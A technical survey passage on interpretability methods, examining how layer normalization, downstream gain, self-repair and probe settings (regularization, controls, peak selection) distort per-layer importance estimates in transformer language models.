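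Later work points to a smaller role for rescaling, at least on one task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used prompts in which two people, say Mary and John, visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They removed the heads that fetch the name and divided the repair exactly among its sources. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits, of which other components supplied 0.83 and the final normalization about 0.14, or a seventh. The normalization's contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits, and beyond about 140 removed heads it became slightly negative, meaning that rescaling added to the damage.

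The two results are compatible. Gupta and colleagues measured the gap between the logits of two names, while Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of one token. Rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it adds less to a small gap than to a large logit. The choice of output score can therefore change how much repair researchers attribute to normalization.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rescaling explains why the backup heads of GPT-2 small become important on the same kind of prompt once researchers remove the main heads. With the normalization factors frozen, the backup heads kept 81% of their gain in importance. The method's score for identifying these heads also rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The backup was therefore real, and rescaling mostly added noise to the measurement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*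 (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes only how to describe such responses, attributing them to counterweights that were already active before the ablation.

### GPT-2 without normalization layers

The most direct way to test how normalization affects a measurement is to repeat the measurement in a model without normalization. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the varying divisor in each normalization layer with its average over many tokens, so that the layer became a linear operation. Replacing every divisor at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time, starting with the MLP inputs and ending with the output step, and trained the model further between replacements. They also added a training penalty that kept the size of the residual stream similar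 across tokens.

The comparison needs a second control because further training alone changes a model. Baroni and colleagues trained copies of the same models for just as long with normalization left in place. The table shows each model's average prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) on text similar to GPT-2's training data.

| Model | Loss with normalization | Loss without normalization | Difference |
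|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

A difference of 0.025 raises perplexity by about 2.5%. Longer training did not close the gap. On a broader collection of text, the XL model without normalization had a median loss close to the original's, but its average loss was 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a very small number of passages. The paper concludes that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later workshop version (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025) claims only that normalization is not essential for comparable performance, which fits the evidence better.

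Baroni and colleagues then compared each head's attribution in GPT-2 Small with its real direct effect, which they measured by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and recomputing the normalization. The average error was 49% of the average real effect in the original model and 58% in the copy with further training. (By this measure, the error for the component that wrote (3, 0) in the earlier example is 50%.) Without normalization, the error was necessarily zero because the output step is then linear.

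Attribution patching is a faster substitute for activation patching that estimates its results from derivatives. On 480 prompts about names like Mary and John, these estimates were no more accurate after normalization was removed, and the curves across layers looked very similar in all three versions of the model. Researchers had suspected that normalization caused much of the error, since the derivative ignores any change parallel to the stream, but other nonlinear steps probably cause most of it.

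Freezing or removing the normalization divisor can also disable a mechanism the model uses. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but raise or lower all logits by nearly the same amount. An equal shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, so direct logit attribution shows these neurons favoring no particular token. They affect the output through normalization. They lengthen the residual stream, which increases the divisor, shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less certain. Replacing the three main confidence neurons with their average values increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without normalization, which was also more overconfident. Freezing normalization during an ablation, which Rushing and Nanda suggest to avoid false repair, would hide these neurons' real contribution.

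The modified models also differ internally from the originals. The norm of the first token's vector reaches about 3,600 in the original GPT-2 Medium but stays between roughly 300 and 500 in the version without normalization. A depth profile from the modified model is therefore more useful as a comparison with the original's profile, not as a correction of it. If a peak appears in both, the varying divisor is unlikely to have produced it.

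Researchers can also train small models without normalization from the start. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) did this for models that learn arithmetic and found that adding RMSNorm preserved the overall patterns but reduced the differences between architectures. Ablations separated the components more cleanly in the models without RMSNorm.

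## Distance from the output

A layer's measured effect also depends on how many layers come after it. Every layer after layer 3 can amplify, cancel or build on what layer 3 writes, while the last layer's contribution passes only through the final normalization and the unembedding.

### Direct effect, total effect and downstream gain

A component's total effect is the change in the output when researchers alter what the component writes and let all later layers respond. Its direct effect is the change when they hold the outputs of all later layers at their original values. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that ablation measures the total effect, while direct logit attribution approximates the direct effect.

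Direct and total effects can rank components differently. Suppose component A adds 1 to the logit for "Paris", and a later component B adds 2, but only when A's vector is in its input. A's direct effect is 1 and its total effect is 3, while B's direct and total effects are both 2. The direct effects rank B first and add up to 3, the combined increase in the logit. The total effects rank A first but add up to 5, because they count B's contribution twice.

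Downstream gain measures how much the later layers enlarge or shrink a small disturbance:

gain(l) = average of ‖F(h(l+1) + εu) − F(h(l+1))‖ / ε

Here h(l+1) is the residual stream just after layer l, and F is the function the later layers apply to turn it into the final residual vector. The disturbance has size ε and a random direction u of length 1, and the average is over many directions and prompts. If the disturbance doesn't change the later layers' outputs, the residual stream carries it to the end unchanged and the gain is 1.

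Suppose a network has 24 layers, each with a direct effect of 1, and each layer multiplies any disturbance from earlier layers by 1.05. The first layer's contribution passes through 23 later layers and grows to 1.05^23, or about 3.07.

| Layer | Direct effect | Total effect, gain 1.05 per later layer | Total effect, gain 0.95 per later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.07 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.18 | 0.44 |
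| 16 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Layer 1 looks about three times as important as layer 24 in the first network, and the ratio is reversed in the second. Researchers who added up the total effects would credit the first 12 layers with 64% of the sum in the first network and 35% in the second.

The unit of disturbance also affects the result. If researchers disturb each layer by 1% of the stream's norm, and the norm grows by 4.5% per layer as in GPT-2 XL, the disturbance at layer 24 is 2.75 times as large as the one at layer 1, which nearly cancels a gain of 1.05 per layer.

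Methods that count only the direct path favor late layers, because early layers often write information that later layers use but the unembedding does not. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects. Gradients and ablations include the indirect paths, so they can favor early layers. *AG-REPA* (2026), a method for training audio models, uses this reasoning to explain why early layers may have more leverage, but presents it as a motivation and not a proof, since later layers may also preserve or weaken a disturbance.

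### Gain in trained models

Different parts of a layer have opposite effects on the gain. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, calculated exact derivatives for each step of a trained model and found that attention and MLPs expand disturbances, while normalization and residual connections counteract the expansion. The balance between these effects varies by model.

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) corrupted prompts with typos and similar errors, then measured the cosine distance between the clean and corrupted activations at each layer. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, between 21% and 60% of the initial difference had disappeared by the final layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, almost none had disappeared, except when the errors were homophones, and the difference tended to grow with depth. The ratio of late to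 early differences also rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.6 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.1 at 14 billion. These figures cover only one kind of disturbance, introduced at the input, so they do not show how much a disturbance introduced at a later layer would grow or shrink. They suggest that distance from the output could bias depth profiles in opposite directions in two models of similar size.

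A steering vector can fade in the same way. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that the part of the residual stream's change lying along an injected vector shrank exponentially over later layers. Injections at a late layer, layer 20, barely affected the output, which the paper attributes partly to this fading and partly to having too few layers left to process the injection. The second explanation fits the result better, because fading alone would weaken early injections more, as they pass through more layers.

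Random directions may also have very different gain from the features researchers care about. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied the exact derivatives of successive layers in Llama 3.1 8B to measure how a small change at each depth affects the final stream. Only about seven of the 4,096 directions at the first layer mattered to the final stream, compared with about 436 at the last layer. Suppose the directions that matter all have equal gain and the rest have none. A feature along a direction that matters would then have about 24 times the gain of a typical random vector at the first layer (√(4096/7)), but only about 3 times at the last. Dividing the feature's scores by the random-vector gain would leave them inflated about eight times more at the first layer than at the last.

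The measured gain also depends on the size of the disturbance. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026), gain varied with direction when the disturbance had size 0.1. At 10^−10, rounding errors dominated, and very different directions all showed similar growth, with very large gains in later layers. A useful gain measurement therefore needs a disturbance about as large as the intervention it will calibrate.

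A layer with a large total effect can still be a bad place to intervene. Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, to repair the damage from corrupted prompts. In the two models where patching worked most reliably, restoring clean activations helped most in early layers, yet early adapters did the most harm on math problems. They attribute the harm to changes that spread through all the later layers. They found that earlier adapters disturbed later activations more in total, but part of that trend arises because the total for an earlier adapter includes more layers.

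### The Hydra effect

Self-repair by later layers can make the total effect smaller than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one attention or MLP layer's output at the final token with its output on other prompts, and measured all the direct effects again.

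McGrath and colleagues had expected ablating a layer to have at least as large an effect as the layer's direct path to the output, since removing a layer might also disrupt the layers after it. For most prompts and layers, the effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't be the cause, because the model was trained without it.

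Some of the compensation came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit and lowered it less once the attention layer stopped raising it. In the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was closest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes after ablation. Almost all the compensation there came from the MLPs, so the 70% figure does not mean that other attention layers restored that much of the logit.

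Ablation understates a component's effect when later layers compensate for its removal. If a middle layer has a direct effect of 1 and later layers restore 70% of it, ablation gives a score of 0.3. A last-layer component with a direct effect of 0.5 could still score 0.5, because only the final normalization can compensate for its removal. Ablation would then rank the last-layer component higher, although it contributes half as much as the middle layer in the intact network.

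Even a total effect of zero is ambiguous. A later component may cancel what an earlier one writes before it reaches the output, or a backup may supply the same information only when the earlier component fails. Measuring direct effects before and after ablation can distinguish these cases. Networks can also repair disturbances other than ablation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that later layers can partly repair early disturbances to the few directions most closely tied to the prediction.

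### Skipping layers

Many studies find that late layers matter less than early ones, and distance from the output could explain some of this. To test what late layers do, Csordás and colleagues separated a layer's influence on later computation from its influence on the current output. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems, then repeated each run with one layer skipped. For every layer after the skipped one, they recorded how much its contribution changed relative to its original size, and kept the largest change across tokens and prompts.

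Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed later layers' contributions much less than skipping one in the first half, but affected the model's predictions about as much. They also skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a second-half layer this way had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token and does not compute results that later steps reuse.

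Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a layer can influence later tokens only if attention in a later layer copies its output, and late layers have few layers after them. But the number of remaining layers falls steadily, whereas the influence on later tokens was already close to zero throughout most of the second half.

The size of each layer's contribution is harder to rule out as an explanation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of contributions relative to the residual stream also drops sharply near the middle, and skipping a small contribution disturbs later layers less. The experiment shows that second-half layers influence later computation less, but not whether later layers would respond less to a contribution of equal size. A further test subtracted one layer's output from each later layer's input separately, so the layers in between could not amplify the change. It identified a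 few strongly interacting pairs of layers, some of them far apart.

Qwen 3 32B was an exception to the pattern. Its early layers contributed less than its late ones, and it seemed to start combining information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the tests on Qwen2.5 models to estimate how much of its depth each one uses. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, Qwen2.5-32B used 69% of its layers if the cutoff was where layers stop erasing existing features and start strengthening them. The figure was 95% if the cutoff was where the logit lens prediction came halfway to the final one, and 97% if it was where the two lists of top five tokens began to overlap substantially. Hu and colleagues conclude that models underuse their depth, but the amount depends heavily on the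 cutoff. They acknowledge that the logit lens measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the halfway measure gave 75% on HellaSwag and 7% on grade-school math.

### The Curse of Depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, propose a cause for weak late layers. The derivative of a pre-norm attention or MLP step is

I + (derivative of the step's function) × (derivative of N)

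where I is the identity, which passes a disturbance on unchanged. The derivative of N shrinks as the stream grows, so the second term shrinks too, and deep layers behave more and more like the identity. Sun and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the whole network's derivative. If the stream's variance grows exponentially, the bound stays below a constant however many layers the network has. If the variance grows linearly, the bound keeps rising with depth.

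The proof assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, and that the constants in the bound are the same at every layer. Training can break the last assumption by giving later layers larger weights, as it did in GPT-2 XL. Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, discourages this.

A layer whose derivative is near the identity may also still do a lot. The derivative describes the response to a disturbance of fixed size, but the difference between two prompts can grow along with the stream. A late layer would then receive the same normalized difference as an early one and could respond just as strongly. In Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements, the derivative moves toward the identity but stays well short of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the second term relative to the whole derivative fell from 0.96 to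 0.52.

Sun and colleagues tested their account by deleting one layer at a time. In several pre-norm models, including Qwen3 and LLaMA2, they could remove many layers beyond the 18th with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In BERT-Large, which normalizes after each step instead of before it, removing late layers did the most harm. BERT differs in many other ways, so they also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalized, and found the same contrast.

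That comparison is the best evidence for their account. A given layer has the same number of layers after it in both small models, so distance from the output alone can't explain the difference. But moving the normalization also changes the downstream gain, so we can't tell from this experiment whether late pre-norm layers compute less or whether the network has become less sensitive to losing them.

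Their other evidence is that neighboring deep layers have very similar activations, but much of that similarity arises because the residual stream is a running sum of layer outputs. Suppose each layer adds a vector of the same size, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The stream then turns by 45 degrees between layers 1 and 2 but by only about 10 degrees between layers 31 and 32, although layers 2 and 32 add equally new information. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) uses this case as the baseline for a score that equals the number of layers if all the layers' states are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly similar. For L layers, the baseline score is 2L/(L+1), which is always below 2 and is 1.94 for 32 layers.

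Fifteen of the 16 models that Gahtan and colleagues tested scored even lower than this baseline, by 20–44%, mainly because the layers' contributions resembled one another. The researchers don't interpret the low scores as evidence of unused depth, since similar contributions can still be necessary.

Tests of the proposed remedy give mixed support for the theory. Sun and colleagues divided each normalization layer's output by the square root of its depth, which slowed the growth in variance and lowered the training loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the same change shifted computation toward earlier layers at both sizes tested, and that predictions settled sooner. Models that gained layers gradually during training did use their late layers more. *LayerRoPE* takes the opposite approach, encouraging the stream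 to grow while controlling each layer by depth, and reports improvements in models of up to 512 layers. Growth of the stream alone therefore does not make late layers useless.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Changes near either end did more damage than changes in the middle. A constant gain per layer can't explain this pattern, because it would make the damage rise or fall steadily with depth.

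Damage from deleting the first layer has a different explanation. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the step that looks up each token's vector. Without it, every later layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, so the damage doesn't measure how much the first layer computes.

Swapping two layers helps separate the effect of their order from the effect of what they compute, because both layers still run. In the middle of the network, swaps did less harm than deletions. This suggests that neighboring middle layers perform useful computations that depend only weakly on which layer runs first, although later layers could also compensate for some of the damage.

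Lad and colleagues combine these results with other measurements to propose four overlapping stages: joining tokens into words and names, building features, forming predictions and sharpening them. The final layers matter in this account, but Sun and colleagues could often delete late layers without lowering MMLU scores. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different outputs. Deleting a layer can change the probabilities of many tokens without changing which of MMLU's four answer choices ranks first.

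Another experiment tested how far back later layers effectively read by giving each layer of GPT-2 XL only the outputs of the previous k layers. The loss was nearly 9 at the smallest k and fell toward the intact model's 3.14 as k increased, most steeply between about 10 and 25. Later layers therefore seem to rely on outputs from well before their immediate neighbors. But the restriction also changes the direction of the residual stream, so some of the increase in loss may come from unfamiliar inputs. A larger k also leaves more of the network untouched, since a limit of 25 layers has no effect on the first 25. Imposing the limit only from layer 20 onward would allow a fair comparison of values of k up to 20, but it would not test earlier layers.

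## Probes: where information can be read

A probe at layer l is trained on that layer's activations, so later layers can't distort its score, however many there are. But a probe still responds more strongly at some depths than at others, for reasons involving its labels, inputs and training settings.

### A probing study step by step

*Model Internal Sleuthing* examines where 25 models represent a word's lemma (its dictionary form, the same for "walk" and "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). The labels came from annotated sentences in six languages. The researchers ran each sentence through a model and saved the residual stream at the target word after every layer, using the last token if the word had several. For each layer and property, they trained a separate linear classifier on 70% of the data, used 10% to choose settings, and measured accuracy on the remaining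 20%.

For English lemmas, linear probes had an accuracy of 0.8–1.0 in the first layers, which declined with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. For inflection, accuracy stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. Small two-layer networks trained as probes for lemmas lost less accuracy with depth, so part of the linear probes' decline came from a change to a format that a linear classifier can't read. A paper that reported only the peaks in linear accuracy would miss this change and place word identity in the first few layers.

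### Why information cannot grow with depth

Let Y be the label and H(l) the residual vectors at all token positions as layer l begins. Each layer computes H(l+1) from H(l) and nothing else, so the data-processing inequality applies:

I(Y; H(l+1)) ≤ I(Y; H(l))

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label. The full set of activations can lose information about the input from one layer to the next but can never gain any. If different inputs always produce different activations, mutual information is the same at every layer, so it can't be used to rank them.

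Probing curves still rise, sometimes steeply. One cause is reformatting. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, probed the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B for the sentiment of phrases such as "wonderful", "not wonderful", "terrible" and "not terrible". The probe used the average of the activations over all tokens, so at layer 0 it had both the adjective and the "not". It still scored 0.500, exactly chance. A linear probe on averaged word vectors adds up one term per word, so "not" always shifts the score in the same direction, whereas the correct answer requires it to lower the score of "wonderful" and raise that of "terrible". Accuracy then climbed to 1.000 by layer 8. The layers had not added information about the phrase. They had combined two pieces of it into a form that a linear probe can read. (The climb was uneven, with a dip from 0.64 to 0.56, but with 64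 test prompts the standard error near chance is about 0.06.)

The other cause is that attention moves information between positions. The inequality covers all positions together, but most probes read only one, which can gain information from the others. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested 25 models of up to 581 million parameters. When they averaged activations over the text, accuracy peaked in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs. When they used only the CLS token, a special token that some models use to summarize a text, it peaked late in 66.8% of runs. The mix of models could explain some of that difference, but in models trained to produce sentence embeddings, accuracy also peaked early with averaging and near the final layer with the CLS token. So accuracy can peak early or late in the same network, depending on which positions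 the probe reads.

A jump in probe accuracy at a layer doesn't necessarily mean that the layer contributed that much information. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) plots the difference in accuracy between neighboring layers as each layer's "incremental layer contribution". Its explanation of the curves is more careful than this label. It attributes them to information being most linearly accessible in the middle layers and later layers mixing it with other signals.

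### Cues already present in the input

Leung's first experiment used plain positive and negative adjectives, and the probe scored 1.000 at layer 0, before the network had computed anything. None of the test adjectives had appeared in training, but that didn't help because words with similar meanings already have similar input vectors. A probe at layer 0 is an easy way to find such cues, and only a later probe's improvement over the layer-0 score can be due to the network's layers.

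Probe accuracy is often only slightly higher at the best layer than at layer 0. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) probed four diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in all positions over many steps rather than from left to right. In MDLM, a 12-layer model, sentiment accuracy was 80.9% at layer 0 and 84.7% at its peak. In the larger Dream, it rose from 88.5% to 98.2%.

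Layer 0 is a weaker check for a probe at the last token, because many prompts end in the same token, whose input vector contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. Comparing the probe with one trained on another model given the same text is more useful. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model that identifies prompts likely to derail its responses. Its balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and peaked at 0.866. The same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter model, which had never produced those responses, reached 0.72 because the derailing prompts were more ambiguous. Only the remaining 14 points or so could be specific to the large model, and the paper acknowledges that some of those may arise because the large model represents the prompt in more detail.

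Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, probed 4- and 8-billion-parameter models during long mathematical reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.81 for both models. A classifier given eleven features of the written text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance.

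### Probe capacity and control tasks

A probe with thousands of inputs can learn a task the network never represents. *Model Internal Sleuthing* measures this with control tasks, a method it adopts from Hewitt and Liang. Each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always be category 3. The probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

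Selectivity can change across layers even when accuracy on the linguistic task stays the same. Word identity is easiest to read in early layers, so control labels should be easiest to memorize there too. Suppose accuracy for inflection is 0.95 at every layer, while control accuracy falls from 0.90 in an early layer to 0.60 in a late one. Selectivity then rises from 0.05 to 0.35, although inflection is equally readable at both depths. Researchers should therefore report both accuracies as well as their difference.

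A simpler control shuffles the labels among the examples to show what a probe scores when there is nothing to learn. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the real probe beat all 200 shuffled runs from layer 16 onward. This control is noisy when there are few examples. Leung reports a selectivity of up to 0.73 on the plain adjectives, so the shuffled probe at the peak layer scored no more than 0.27, where chance was 0.5. The real accuracy was at or near 1.000 across almost the whole network, so the peak came from an unusually bad control run.

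### Weight penalties and activation size

Researchers usually penalize large weights to stop a probe from overfitting. *Model Internal Sleuthing* gives the standard formula for ridge regression:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X contains the activations, Y contains the labels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Along a direction where the squared activations add up to S, the penalty multiplies the probe's response by S/(S + λ). If S = 1 and λ = 1, the penalty halves the response. If the activations are eight times larger and λ stays the same, S is 64 and the penalty reduces the response by less than 2%.

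A fixed λ therefore constrains the probe more at layers with small activations. Reblitz-Richardson measured nearly eightfold growth in activation size across the layers of OLMo-2 1B, which would make the penalty act about 60 times as strongly in early layers as in late ones. The penalty mainly suppresses directions with little variance. Unlike shrinking every response equally, this can change which class scores highest, because some labels depend on those directions. The resulting bias can favor either early or late layers, because the weaker penalty in late layers also allows more overfitting.

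*Model Internal Sleuthing* used a λ of 0.01 at every layer. Because this was added to a sum over thousands of words, it is probably too small to explain the decline in lemma accuracy. The choice of λ matters a great deal in other settings. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) varied a similar penalty in three models. For truthfulness and sentiment, AUROC was 0.96–0.98 when the penalty was near the activations' average within-class variance, and 0.60–0.89 when it was so strong that the probe ignored the variance. The average variance was about 0.01 per coordinate in their Llama model and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma, so they set λ as a multiple of it.

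Learning rates cause a similar problem for probes trained in small steps. With plain gradient descent, each step changes the probe's output in proportion to the square of the activations' size, so a probe trained on activations eight times larger learns 64 times faster. If the probes for every layer get the same number of steps, those trained on small activations may not have finished learning.

Standardizing each coordinate before training removes most of this dependence on scale. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) and *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* both do so. Large directions shared by many coordinates remain after standardization, and removing them requires whitening. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a classifier that assigned each example to the nearest class average distinguished five emotions with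 an accuracy of 0.24–0.40 on raw activations and over 0.90 after whitening.

### Ceilings and flat peaks

Accuracy can't rank layers once it reaches 1.000, so some researchers measure noise tolerance instead. Equal differences in score stop being equivalent well before that point. Sadeghi and Becker convert some of their AUROC scores to d′, the distance between two bell curves that would produce the same score. Going from 0.60 to 0.62 adds about 0.07 to d′, while going from 0.96 to 0.98 adds about 0.43. Layers may therefore differ even where the curve looks flat near the top, although measuring those differences takes many examples.

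More often, the differences are negligible and the paper still reports a peak. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions such as who directed a film. They collected six answers to each question and trained probes at ten depths to predict whether any of the six would be correct.

| Relative depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
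| 1/8 | 0.782 | 0.764 | 0.650 |
| 3/8 | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| 1/2 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.937 |
| 5/8 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.928 |
| 7/8 | 0.921 | 0.943 | 0.915 |

From three eighths of the depth upward, the scores stay within 0.01 of the maximum in Llama and Qwen and within 0.03 in Gemma. Llama's best layer is 28 of 32, but its 95% interval (0.913–0.929) overlaps that of layer 14 (0.906–0.923). Comparing only the peaks would suggest that Llama computes much later than Gemma whether it can answer. The rise before three eighths is large and appears in all three models, so that is the part of the curve that needs explaining.

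Choosing the best layer on the test data also inflates its score. Suppose ten layers are equally readable and each measurement has an independent error of 0.01. The highest score will be about 0.015 too high on average, and each layer is equally likely to have it. Real errors are less independent because every layer is tested on the same examples. To avoid this, *Character Information in Language Models* chooses the layer on one part of the data and measures accuracy on another. Using the same data for both would have raised the reported accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. That is too small to affect the claim that a property is readable, but it is as large as the differences between layers on a plateau.

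Small differences in probe performance between layers can also reverse from one model to the next. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a middle-layer probe had a higher AUROC than a last-layer probe in four of six models and a lower AUROC in the other two, with no gap above 0.03.

Reporting a range of layers is less misleading than reporting a single peak. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) lists every layer that scores within one standard error of the best. For one of its five targets, that range covers nearly the whole network, and the paper warns against treating the peak as a claim about depth.

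### Readable and used

Even a well-measured peak shows only where a probe can read information. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared where a probe can read information with where the model uses it. They studied Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model trained on text and images. Their probe distinguished text problems about following directions on a grid from ones about evaluating logical expressions, and it scored 1.000 at all 32 layers. The two kinds of problem use different words ("left" and "forward" against "True" and "and"), so the probe could distinguish them without relying on anything the network had computed.

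They then removed one direction from the residual stream, the difference between the model's average text and image vectors. Removing it at layer 5 cut accuracy on the grid problems by 27.6 points and slightly raised accuracy on the logic problems. In a separate run, removing it at layer 20 had no effect. The causal effect was therefore concentrated in the early layers, although the probing curve was flat. It is less certain what the ablation broke. Accuracy on the grid problems, which have yes-or-no answers, fell from 42% to about 14%, far below guessing, so the model may often have failed to give a valid answer.

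The comparison is also uneven, because the probe used all 4,096 coordinates while the ablation removed only one direction. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the probe to that direction, it averaged above 0.94 through layer 15 and only 0.68 in the later half. This pattern is closer to the causal result but still much broader. In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the strongest causal effect separated the two kinds of problem with 0.54 accuracy, worse than the 0.83 average for random directions.

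Steering gives a similar contrast. Sadeghi and Becker measured both curves in the same models. In Llama, their steering addition was equal to 10% of the stream's norm. The steering columns below show how much the model's preference for true answers or positive words changed.

| Concept in Llama-3.1-8B | Probe AUROC, layer 10 | Probe AUROC, layer 24 | Steering effect, layer 10 | Steering effect, layer 24 |
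|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.946 | 0.939 | 0.455 | 0.041 |
| Sentiment | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.300 | 0.974 |

Between these layers, both concepts stay almost equally readable, but the effect of steering falls by about nine tenths for truthfulness and triples for sentiment. The probing curve doesn't reflect either change. Some of the rise for sentiment may occur because steering at late layers directly promotes the scored words, such as "great".

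Wang and colleagues tested whether the best layer for probing is also the best for steering in three omni-modal models, which accept text, audio and images. They probed for five emotions and steered generated text toward three of them. They preregistered that probing and steering would count as separated if their layer-by-layer curves either had a correlation below 0.30 or peaked at least five layers apart.

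| Model | Probe peak (relative depth) | Steering peak (relative depth) | Gap in layers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.00 | 0.74 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.81 | 0.48 | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o | 0.29 | 0.54 | 9 | 0.36 |

All three models met the criterion for the gap, but none met the criterion for the correlation. Wang and colleagues conclude that reading and steering are "carried by different layers", which is stronger than these results support. The curves are positively correlated, and the gap criterion depends on the exact position of two peaks. In Qwen, steering peaked at layer 20, where the probe had already reached 95% of its maximum, so that layer was also nearly the best for reading.

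The headline 26-fold difference in steering strength comes from comparing steering at four middle layers with steering at only the last layer. With one layer each, the ratio is about 7, and the 95% interval for the middle layer's effect just includes zero. A separate sweep over all 28 layers found the strongest effects in the middle and almost none near the end. The advice not to steer at the last layer just because a probe peaks there is therefore sound, at least for Qwen. The evidence from MiniCPM-o is weaker, because steering it toward joy at four layers had no detectable effect.

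Zhou and colleagues studied MDLM and SEDD, two diffusion models with the same architecture and training data but different training objectives. In SEDD, steering sentiment had more effect at the layers where probes also performed slightly better. Steering changed the share of positive texts by 91 percentage points at layers 8–10 and by 39 at layers 5–7. In MDLM, probes performed best at layer 8, but steering had more effect at layers 5–7 (74 points) than at layers 9–11 (60 points).

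Zhou and colleagues attribute MDLM's decline to distance from the output. But SEDD has the same number of layers after each point and shows the reverse, so distance alone can't explain the decline. They suggest that the training objective determines whether the peaks separate. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it isn't yet established because there is only one model per objective. MDLM's probing curve is also nearly flat over these layers, between 82.7% and 84.7%, so the separation there comes mostly from the steering results.

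### What a probing curve shows well

In Leung's second experiment, no linear probe could solve the task from the averaged input vectors, so the perfect score at layer 8 means that the first eight layers had combined the adjective with the negation. The score doesn't identify which layer or component did this, or show that the model uses the result. To attribute the result to training, we would also need to show that an untrained network fails the test.

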